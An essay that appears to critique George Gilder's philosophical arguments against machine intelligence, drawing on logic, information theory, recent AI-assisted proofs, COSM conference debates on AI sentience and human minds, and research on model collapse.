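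Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) did something similar with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts that were missing from human games and that a second network could learn. They then turned these concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, who did better on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. Four players is a small sample, and practice may explain part of the gain, but the grandmasters' learning is hard to explain if the program did nothing but meaningless shuffling.

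Gilder often points out that a map of California is not California. He also writes that knowing the state of every molecule in a computer won't reveal its contents without the source code. In 2025, however, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, identified concepts inside one of its models that nobody had written source code for. They found that when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then output Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model output Sacramento.

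None of this shows that the models are conscious. Some machines have meaning if it is a reliable connection between an internal state and a thing, and the system uses that connection to determine what it does. But if meaning requires conscious experience, no one has a test for that experience, and Gilder assumes that machines lack it without showing why.

Gilder tries to support his argument with quantum mechanics, suggesting that the observer plays the part of Peirce's interpretant. He cites the quantum Zeno effect, in which repeated observation stops a system from changing. But an observer in this sense needn't be conscious. Wayne Itano and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1990 using short pulses of laser light to make the measurements.

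### Logic

Larsson's review for Investing by the Books summarizes the argument from logic, which comes to roughly this:

1. Gödel showed that no logical system is complete, and Turing showed that a system cannot supply its own axioms.
2. A computer is a logical system, so it needs a programmer outside it, which Turing called an oracle.
3. The human mind can fill this role because it is free of the computer's limits.
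4. So no computer can replace the human mind.

The claim that people are free of the limits carries the argument, and neither Gödel nor Turing proved it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931 and slightly strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, concerns formal systems, each of which consists of axioms and rules of proof. Suppose that a formal system *F* meets three conditions:

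- A computer program could list its axioms.
- It can carry out basic arithmetic with whole numbers.
- It is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Then there is a statement in the language of *F* that *F* can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, *F* would be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, which means *G* is true.

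The theorem doesn't say where axioms come from. A system can even prove its own axioms, in one line each, by stating them.

Turing's oracle is a mathematical device for comparing unsolvable problems, and it has little to do with programmers. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1939 he imagined a machine that could consult an "oracle" for answers to such questions. The oracle would have to be right about every possible program. Turing said almost nothing about it except that it "cannot be a machine", which may be what attracted Gilder.

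No human programmer can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For example, a program can check whole numbers one after another and stop only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. No programmer could say whether that program would stop until November 2026, when a proof found with AI showed that it never will.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, tried more carefully to draw a conclusion about the mind from Gödel's theorem. Suppose that a person's mathematical ability is equivalent to some formal system *F*. *F* can't prove its Gödel statement *G*. But the person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true. So the person can do something that *F* can't, and is not equivalent to *F*. The same reasoning applies to any other system, so no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

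But Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. Ordinary formal systems of arithmetic can prove that conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person has to know that *F* is consistent, and if *F* describes everything the person believes about mathematics, this means knowing that those beliefs never conflict. People aren't known to be consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years building arithmetic on axioms he took to be obvious, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

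An AI system does not have to be consistent. Language models, like mathematicians, make mistakes and correct some of them. Turing made this point in 1947, when he told an audience in London that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

### Creativity

Gilder's last argument starts from Shannon's theory of information. He also relies on Marks's view that human creativity is non-computable, and on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The premises are:

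1. Information consists of surprises.
2. Creating something means producing new information, which Gilder calls "high-entropy".
3. A deterministic machine produces no surprises, because its program and input already fix its output.
4. So a computer cannot create.

Creating something isn't the same as producing entropy, and Shannon's formula makes this easy to check. If a source produces messages with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy in bits per message is:

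*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Gilder writes that the "high-entropy phenomena" of free minds cannot readily be measured by the metrics of computer science, but entropy is one of those metrics. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has about 0.47 bits because its tosses are easier to guess. A thousand tosses of the fair coin carry 1,000 bits, the maximum for a thousand tosses, yet nobody would call them creative. If creativity were entropy, an engineer could supply it by connecting a computer to a source of random noise, which many computers already have.

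Surprise also depends on what the observer expects. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. By Shannon's formula, a move with that probability carries about 13 bits of surprise. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

Chaitin's measure of complexity doesn't depend on an observer. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the same idea independently in the 1960s. The first million digits of pi look random and pass the usual statistical tests, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them, so their complexity is tiny. A million digits chosen at random almost certainly have no such short program, and their complexity is about 3.3 million bits. By this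 measure the random digits contain far more information than the digits of pi, though they interest no one.

The premise about deterministic machines is partly right, because a program can't print anything much more complex, in Chaitin's sense, than the program and its input together. But the same limit applies to the mathematics people most admire. Given a set of axioms and a provable statement, a short program can list every possible proof in order of length, check each one, and print the first that works. However long that proof is, it contains hardly any information beyond the axioms, the statement and the program. This is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The program is useless in practice because it would run for longer than the universe is likely to last. The mathematicians' achievement is finding a proof in a reasonable time, and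 neither Shannon's measure of information nor Chaitin's takes time into account.

The Independent Institute's reviewer noticed that Gilder says Chaitin has a mathematics of creativity and that computers aren't creative in its sense, but never explains why they couldn't be.

### Proofs from machines

In late 2026, a mathematical proof provided better evidence about machine creativity than definitions could. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis in simple terms in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The number of primes up to *n* is close to the number one would expect if each whole number *x* above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, with an error not much larger than the square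 root of *n*. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 primes and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove that this pattern continues forever.

Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, and looked forward to explanations of its "new ideas". In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. So in Chaitin's sense the proof added almost nothing to what mathematicians already had, but it settled the best-known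 problem in their subject.

Alpöge did a good deal of the work, choosing the ideas to combine and the setting to try them in. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that a machine can contribute original mathematics, but it doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

A result posted three days later separates the human and AI contributions more clearly. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to connect a group of towns. Computer scientists had long had a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best method without them was very slightly slower. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning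 Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) achieves proportional running time without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra and checked its work, then simplified and clarified it.

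The October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, makes it difficult to maintain that the models only recombine what people have written. It was among 372 results that OpenAI released together. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, found the paper horribly written. But she also said, in messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *Shtetl-Optimized*, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using.

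Some critics accept that the proofs are correct but deny that they achieve much. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be something people can share and understand. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, made a related point when he said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". That was fair when the proof was 17 million lines that nobody had read. But on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The mathematicians behind the spanning-tree paper had already worked through their proof. Whether people understand a proof is also a separate question from whether finding it took creativity.

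Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes another complaint, one Peirce would have recognized. A fellow researcher told him that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and he has a point, since hardly any human mathematician has come up with one either. People did choose the problems in all of these cases, but Gilder's argument applies to solving problems too. If a computer can't create, it shouldn't have been able to supply the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm.

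### Materialism and danger

The Independent Institute, which reviewed the book, was friendly to Gilder and hosted him for a conversation about it in October 2021. The reviewer calls his arguments "generally sound" but complains that he raises deep topics, such as the quantum Zeno effect and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in one sentence and drops them in the next. The reviewer warns that the book can feel to a newcomer like a "Gish Gallop", a debating tactic of making so many points so quickly that no one can answer them all.

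The reviewer also thinks that the philosophical arguments are the strongest ones against AGI, because optimists can always ask for more time to solve an engineering problem, and that they depend on whether the mind is a product of material forces. The reviewer is right about where the disagreement lies, but this means the arguments themselves add little. A brain described in purely physical terms has no more meaning than a pile of Go stones. If brains can produce meaning anyway, Gilder needs to explain why computers can't, and his explanation is that the mind is more than the brain. Econlib quotes a line from his earlier work in which he says that consciousness is the source of thought and does not emerge from it. Nothing in Gödel or Shannon compels a reader to believe this, and a reader who already does can rule out machine minds without them.

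Even if Gilder were right about all of this, it wouldn't follow that AI poses no threat. AlphaGo didn't need to know it was playing a game to beat Lee Sedol. The smallpox virus understood nothing and killed hundreds of millions of people. In Searle's argument, the room gives perfect answers in Chinese whether or not anything inside it understands them, and a room that gave equally good answers about how to break into a bank's computers would be dangerous either way.

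Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines that are better than people at designing machines, not machines that understand. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof alone doesn't settle the question, because skill at mathematics is not the same as skill at hacking or at designing AI systems. Answering it requires measuring what the systems can do, what they tend to do and how well people can control them. People can measure all of this without first deciding whether the systems think.

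## The AI debates at COSM, 2019 to 2026

Several COSM sessions on AI were genuine debates. Nearly all the published accounts come from the Discovery Institute, mostly through Mind Matters, and they tend to end with the institute's side of the argument. The institute has also posted recordings of many sessions on YouTube.

### Will machines surpass people?

Kurzweil spoke at the first meeting, in October 2019, and repeated his forecast that people will merge with computers by 2045. The panel that followed was unconvinced, according to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, warned that people who extrapolate exponentials can be "exponentially wrong". Kurzweil had talked of computers reading 100 million sentences, and Etzioni replied that they only retrieve words. He also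 asked what the program that taught itself chess in four hours had done for anyone lately.

A month earlier, Etzioni's institute had announced that its program Aristo could answer more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam, excluding those with diagrams. His complaint was about timing, not the technology itself. "Don't mistake a clear view for a short distance," he told the audience, and he imagined a press release announcing an "artificial scientist", which he thought most people would distrust. Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Nearer or Still Impossible?*, a later rewrite of the same report, adds that science needs creativity and that machines don't really have any. This isn't in the original report, so it is probably the site's view and not Etzioni's.

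The distance turned out to be fairly short in at least one science. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI research also suits an AI system unusually well, because the experiments run on computers and the results come back quickly. Chemists and physicians have to deal with physical processes that are slower to give results. Claude is therefore not a general artificial scientist, but the idea of one can now be taken seriously. Etzioni's other example, that nobody wants a machine to deliver a grave diagnosis, is about what patients want and would hold even if the machine's diagnosis were better than the doctor's.

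George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, objected to Kurzweil's claim that AlphaGo Zero had needed no instructions. He said that someone "must define the incentive structure", meaning that people had to tell the program what counts as winning. He was right, and the same was true of MuZero, which DeepMind announced a few weeks later. MuZero mastered Go and chess without a copy of the rules to plan with, but it still needed someone to score who had won. This is little evidence of how capable a machine can become, though, since people didn't choose their own appetite for food or company either. Montañez made a stronger point when he warned that such systems are only as good as their data, and cited a hiring tool that Amazon had dropped because it was biased against women.

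Marks compared the Singularity to the homunculus, the artificial little man that alchemists hoped to make, and predicted that history would remember the two in the same way. He added that non-algorithmic things "cannot be uploaded". The comparison is risky because alchemists also wanted to turn other metals into gold, and physicists have since done it in particle accelerators, at enormous expense.

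At the 2019 meeting, Craig Mundie described DeepMind's success at predicting how proteins fold. In a report for COSM, Gilder took this as proof that computers can explore "any deterministic regime at gigahertz speeds", but held that the world and human minds are not deterministic. He credited the result to AlphaGo, but it came from a separate DeepMind program, AlphaFold. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory, and does not work through a deterministic process step by step. Its 2020 version also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

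COSM's 2021 schedule lists two speakers on the same question but doesn't record what they said. Erik Larson was scheduled to explain "Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do", from his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Larson and Gilder both rely on Peirce in their books, but they use different parts of his work. Peirce called a guess at the best explanation "abduction". For example, someone who finds the street wet and the sky clear may suspect a street-cleaning truck. Larson argues that deduction and learning from examples can't together produce such guesses, and that nobody knew how to program them. This is a better argument than Gilder's about the interpretant, because it leads to a prediction about what machines will fail to do. Progress in language models has since weakened it, because they learned from examples and now routinely suggest likely causes for a software fault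 or a strange test result.

Kai-Fu Lee, the former president of Google China, was to appear by video to discuss *AI 2041*, a book of short stories by the novelist Chen Qiufan with Lee's commentary on the technology in them. Lee expected AI to change most of working life within twenty years but doubted that AGI would come in that time.

Kurzweil returned in 2023 with a nearer date. Mind Matters' *COSM 2023 Now on YouTube!* quotes him as saying that AI was "exactly where it should be" to reach human level by 2029, and that it would then immediately surpass people in every way. The 2029 forecast looks much less extravagant now than it did then, but there is no comparable evidence for the merger with machines in 2045.

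The argument over hype continued in 2024, when Marks, Dembski and Gilder were scheduled for a panel called "It's Just an Apparition: Unmasking AI Hype", according to COSM's *About* page for that year. The title strongly suggests that they thought AI was overhyped. No one from an AI company was on that panel, though Andrew Mayne, who used to work at OpenAI, was scheduled for another session the same day. For the morning of November 19, 2026, COSM scheduled Mayne to interview Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, in a session called "AI Boom or Bust?"

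### Can a machine be sentient?

At COSM in November 2022, Blake Lemoine debated Marks and Montañez on whether Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine, then the most famous believer in machine minds, had worked in Google's Responsible AI division, where long conversations with LaMDA persuaded him that it might be sentient. Google fired him after he published a transcript. Mind Matters' *Experts At COSM Debate Whether Chatbot Was Sentient* (2022) calls him an "entirely civil and polite" opponent.

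Marks began with the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. He thinks this judges by outward appearance. To illustrate, he showed four real people's faces and four computer-generated ones, and it was hard to tell which were real. He said only the real people had ever been children or felt love. He prefers the Lovelace test, which a computer passes, in his wording, if it "does something beyond the intent of the programmer".

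Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the test in 2001, in a stricter form. (Ferrucci later led the team behind Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*) They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". A machine *A*, designed by a person *H*, passes if:

- *A* produces some output *o*.
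- *A* can repeat the process that produced *o*, so that *o* is not a hardware fluke.
- *H*, or anyone with *H*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *A* produced *o* from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Marks's version of the test depends on what the programmers intended, while the original depends on whether they can explain the result. AlphaGo's programmers intended it to win but did not intend the strange move it played against Lee Sedol. Whether it passes Marks's test depends on which intent is counted, and a critic can always pick the broader one and say it fails. The original test has the opposite fault, because today's models seem to pass it rather easily. Engineers can trace a few steps of a language model's work, but nobody at OpenAI could explain in full how a model arrived at a new algorithm. Since the models pass only because their makers can't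 explain them, the same models would start to fail, without having changed, if interpretability researchers explained everything next year.

Montañez offered a more practical test. He asks a chatbot "adversarial questions", ones its makers didn't prepare it for, and expects its nonsensical answers to show that it never understood anything. Mind Matters illustrates his case with an exchange from Lemoine's transcript. A colleague of Lemoine's told LaMDA that it reminded him of Johnny 5, a film robot that becomes conscious when lightning strikes it. LaMDA answered that it was "a bit afraid of lightning" and wasn't sure this would work for it. Mind Matters objects that fear wouldn't stop lightning from working, and that a machine that still needed lightning to become conscious couldn't yet be afraid.

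The objection is weaker than it looks. LaMDA's replies had described it as already sentient throughout, so it wasn't waiting for anything, and a nervous child might have made the same remark. Its answer about joy is much harder to excuse. When Lemoine asked what gave it joy, its reply included spending time with friends and family, though it had no family.

Montañez also distrusted how people excuse such mistakes. Lemoine had compared LaMDA to a child of seven or eight who knows physics. Montañez recalled an older chatbot that its defenders had presented as an immigrant teenager, so that any silly answer could be put down to poor English or teenage joking. This was almost certainly Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian and fooled a third of the judges at a London event in 2014.

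Montañez's method is excellent for finding faults. Mind Matters reports that researchers trained a program to look for blind spots in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won between 50 and 99 percent of its games, depending on how far ahead KataGo was looking. A strong amateur then learned the trick and beat superhuman Go programs himself. But KataGo still easily beats everyone who doesn't know the trick. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes that people can't see. An adversarial question can show where a system's understanding stops, but it takes many failures of unrelated kinds to suggest that the system understands nothing.

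Lemoine replied that nobody had programmed LaMDA to say particular things. He said it had learned to talk, that its training data were "analogous to the experiences that a human has had", and that its neural network resembled the human one. He was right about the learning, and Mind Matters was wrong to write as if programmers had supplied the phrases. But the analogy is loose, because LaMDA's data consisted of about 1.5 trillion words of text, thousands of times what a person hears while growing up, and included no physical experiences such as touching or eating. Unlike a person, LaMDA also stopped learning when its training ended.

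Lemoine's point about learning weakens his case. A system that has learned to write from people will describe joy and fear as people do, whether or not it feels them. Janelle Shane, who writes about AI's oddities, showed this in 2022 when she interviewed GPT-3 as though it were a squirrel and it described life as a squirrel. Chatbots' denials that they are conscious prove just as little, since companies train them on how to answer.

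Lemoine told the audience that he wasn't trying to convert anyone. He said it would be obvious to people once they had used the systems then kept in "secret labs". Twenty days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. It hasn't become obvious, but he was partly right about public opinion. In a survey of 300 Americans that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, two thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and those who used it more were more inclined to think so.

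### Are people machines?

In 2025 the same dispute returned as a debate over whether people are machines. If they are, then at least one kind of machine can think. Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon at Stony Brook University, and Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, debated the question over dinner on November 19, as Mind Matters' *Are Human Beings Machines?* (2025) describes. The schedule on COSM's *2025 Speakers* page also lists Marks on the panel, but the institute's reports of the evening name Gilder as the respondent and don't mention Marks.

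Egnor holds that reason and free will come "through the brain, but not from it". Mind Matters' *Does Neuroscience Show That We Are Mere Biological Machines?* (2025) presents the two pieces of evidence he considers his best. By his count, people have had 250 million epileptic seizures in the past two centuries, and American surgeons have mapped the brains of some 400,000 awake patients. He said that seizures and electrodes have produced movements, sensations, memories and emotions, but never reasoning or an act of free will.

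"Never" is too strong. Neurologists have long described "forced thinking", in which a seizure brings on an intrusive thought. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported that a current applied to the parietal cortex made awake patients want to move a hand or a foot. With a stronger current, the patients believed they had moved when they hadn't. Egnor could fairly answer that an urge is not a decision. But one wouldn't expect an electrode to produce a syllogism, because reasoning takes the coordinated work of many regions. An electrode can interrupt reasoning, which is why surgeons sometimes have patients do arithmetic while they map the brain.

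Egnor's other evidence comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. Alice Cronin, then at MIT, showed one half of the brain a violin and the other half an artist's palette, a toilet plunger and a stethoscope. The patients matched the violin with the palette, since both belong to the arts. "No part of these people's brains has seen both things," Egnor said, so he thinks something other than the brain must have compared them. When Cronin published work of this kind in 1986, as Alice Cronin-Golomb, she instead attributed the matching to "subcortical transfer", in which information crosses through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeons leave connected.

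Egnor also described Cindy, a girl who was fully conscious although she was born without most of her brain. Her case may well show that consciousness needs less brain than textbooks say, but it can't show that consciousness needs no brain, because children like her still have a working brainstem.

Shermer put the chance that Egnor is right at 1 on a scale from 1 to 99, and allowed that good arguments might raise it to 10. Mind Matters' *Skeptic Michael Shermer's (Non)-Vision of the Soul* (2025) reports his main complaint, that "soul" doesn't explain anything. A century ago people attributed the body's workings to a vital force, and biologists dropped the idea once they had found the mechanisms. He asked how something immaterial could move the muscles of the throat or respond to a drug, and why anyone who can reason without a brain would need one. Egnor answered that reason and the will have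 no location, so it makes no sense to ask where they come from, and that quantum mechanics is stranger than anything he had proposed. But unlike quantum mechanics, which predicts measurements to many decimal places, Egnor's theory doesn't predict which injuries will impair a person's reasoning.

Gilder, asked for his view, repeated that materialism is a superstition and called it "a kind of a derangement". He complained that materialists have to force all of quantum theory into their "sterile dogmas", though many physicists are materialists. Shermer's position removes the reason Egnor and Gilder give for thinking that a computer can't have a mind, but it doesn't establish that any computer has one or that anyone will ever build one that does.

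The 2026 agenda scheduled a less theological discussion, "What Makes a Mind?", between the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri and Jay Richards, the institute fellow who moderated the Egnor debate. Suri wrote *The Emergent Mind* (2025) with Jay McClelland, one of the psychologists who revived neural networks in the 1980s. New Books Network summarizes the book as arguing that conscious experience is a small part of brain activity, and that an artificial neural network can capture that activity. Such networks began as models of how people think and only later became the basis of AI. If Suri and McClelland are right, Lemoine's comparison of LaMDA's network with the human one was crude but not silly.

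### Will generative AI decay?

At the 2023 meeting Montañez offered an argument that doesn't depend on souls. He said that ChatGPT, if trained only on its own outputs, "would very quickly devolve", and concluded that people contribute something these systems don't. Mind Matters' *The Limits and Possibilities of Artificial Intelligence*, a 44-minute recording of the panel, uses the technical name for the effect, model collapse. On the same panel, Marks spoke about the Chinese room, and Dembski spoke about digital immortality and the limits of computing power.

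Model collapse happens because a model never sees everything and so loses rare things first. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand uses a certain word, and that a model learns from a thousand sentences:

1. The chance that the word is missing from all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.
2. If it is missing, the model doesn't learn the word and never writes it.
3. The next model learns only from what this one wrote, so the word can't come back.
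4. Each later generation loses more rare words in the same way, while its small errors pile up on those it inherited.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

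Montañez was therefore right about his locked room. But nobody trains a commercial model in one, and the details make an enormous difference. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if each generation's output joins the existing data instead of replacing them. They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line rule to noisy examples. Let *d* be the number of quantities the rule uses, *T* the number of examples in each batch, and σ² the variance of the noise. The expected error of the *n*th model is:

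- Replacing the data: *n* × σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)
- Accumulating the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

When new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, the *n*th batch is one part in *n* of the whole, so its noise shifts the model by only 1/*n* as much. Variance scales with the square of that shift, so the *n*th generation adds 1/*n*² as much error as the first. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error, however many generations there are. With 10 quantities, 1,011 examples a batch and a noise variance of 1, the first model has an error of 0.01. By the hundredth generation the error is 1.00 if the data were replaced and about 0.016 if they accumulated.

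Language models aren't linear regressions, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small models to write children's stories, generate images of faces and predict the shapes of molecules. Accumulating data makes each round of training more expensive, and the guarantee assumes that somebody keeps the original human data.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, went further in a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict, and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on conditions no developer would choose, such as throwing away all the real data. They still think that rare kinds of content may fade even while the average error stays low, and that this deserves more attention.

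A system that learns from its own output needn't get worse if something in it can tell good output from bad. AlphaGo Zero could improve by playing itself because the rules of Go determined who had won each game. Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Montañez's worry has more force for essays or jokes, which have no such check. Human learning needs checks too. A science would also decline if its members only read one another's work and never ran an experiment.

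Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, gave a talk at the same meeting about making the world more computable. He then joined Gilder and Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, to discuss Turing machines and language models. Wolfram is known for the idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some processes will do, even quite simple ones, is to run them step by step. He has written that no neural network can learn a shortcut through such a process. This limit applies to human brains as well as to AI.

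### Gilder since the book

Gilder has kept his main conclusion. After *Gaming AI* he told the journalist Vish Gain that the threat he saw in AI was "that people worship it and defer to it". In his invitation to the 2026 conference, on COSM's *About* page, he promises human minds "operating on just a dozen watts", a figure from the book, and contrasts them with "small-minded logic machines". He opens the invitation with Einstein's remark, from a 1933 lecture in Oxford, that conclusions reached by logic alone are empty of reality. Einstein meant that knowledge has to begin and end in experience, so the remark is awkward to use against systems that learn nearly everything from data.

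Gilder has mostly dropped the supporting arguments. In his conference invitations of 2024, 2025 and 2026, he leaves out Gödel, Peirce and the six assumptions, and simply contrasts matter with mind. In 2025 he asked whether people are "ultimately matter or mind" and reported that the vibes were shifting toward mind.

Gilder's target has changed the most. In 2020 he was mainly attacking a belief about the future. By 2024 he was attacking giant data centers, and hoping for "cool personal supercomputers" and a "real intelligence" as widely spread as human minds. His remedy is wafer-scale computing. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it up. A wafer-scale processor keeps the disc whole, so data don't have to travel between separate chips. In his *Wall Street Journal* article *The Microchip Era Is About to End*, Gilder (2025) predicted data centers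 the size of a box. At COSM two weeks later, he said that wafer scale would have the same effect on the economy as the smartphone.

Gilder may be right about the hardware, as he has been before. But his praise for wafer-scale processors fits oddly with his book, which counted the slow traffic between memory and processor among the obstacles to a machine mind. These processors get around that obstacle, and they are mainly used to run AI models faster. They also haven't shrunk the data center so far. Cerebras, the company whose wafers Gilder praises, sells a machine that draws up to 23 kilowatts, as much as nearly two thousand human brains. In January 2026, it agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing.
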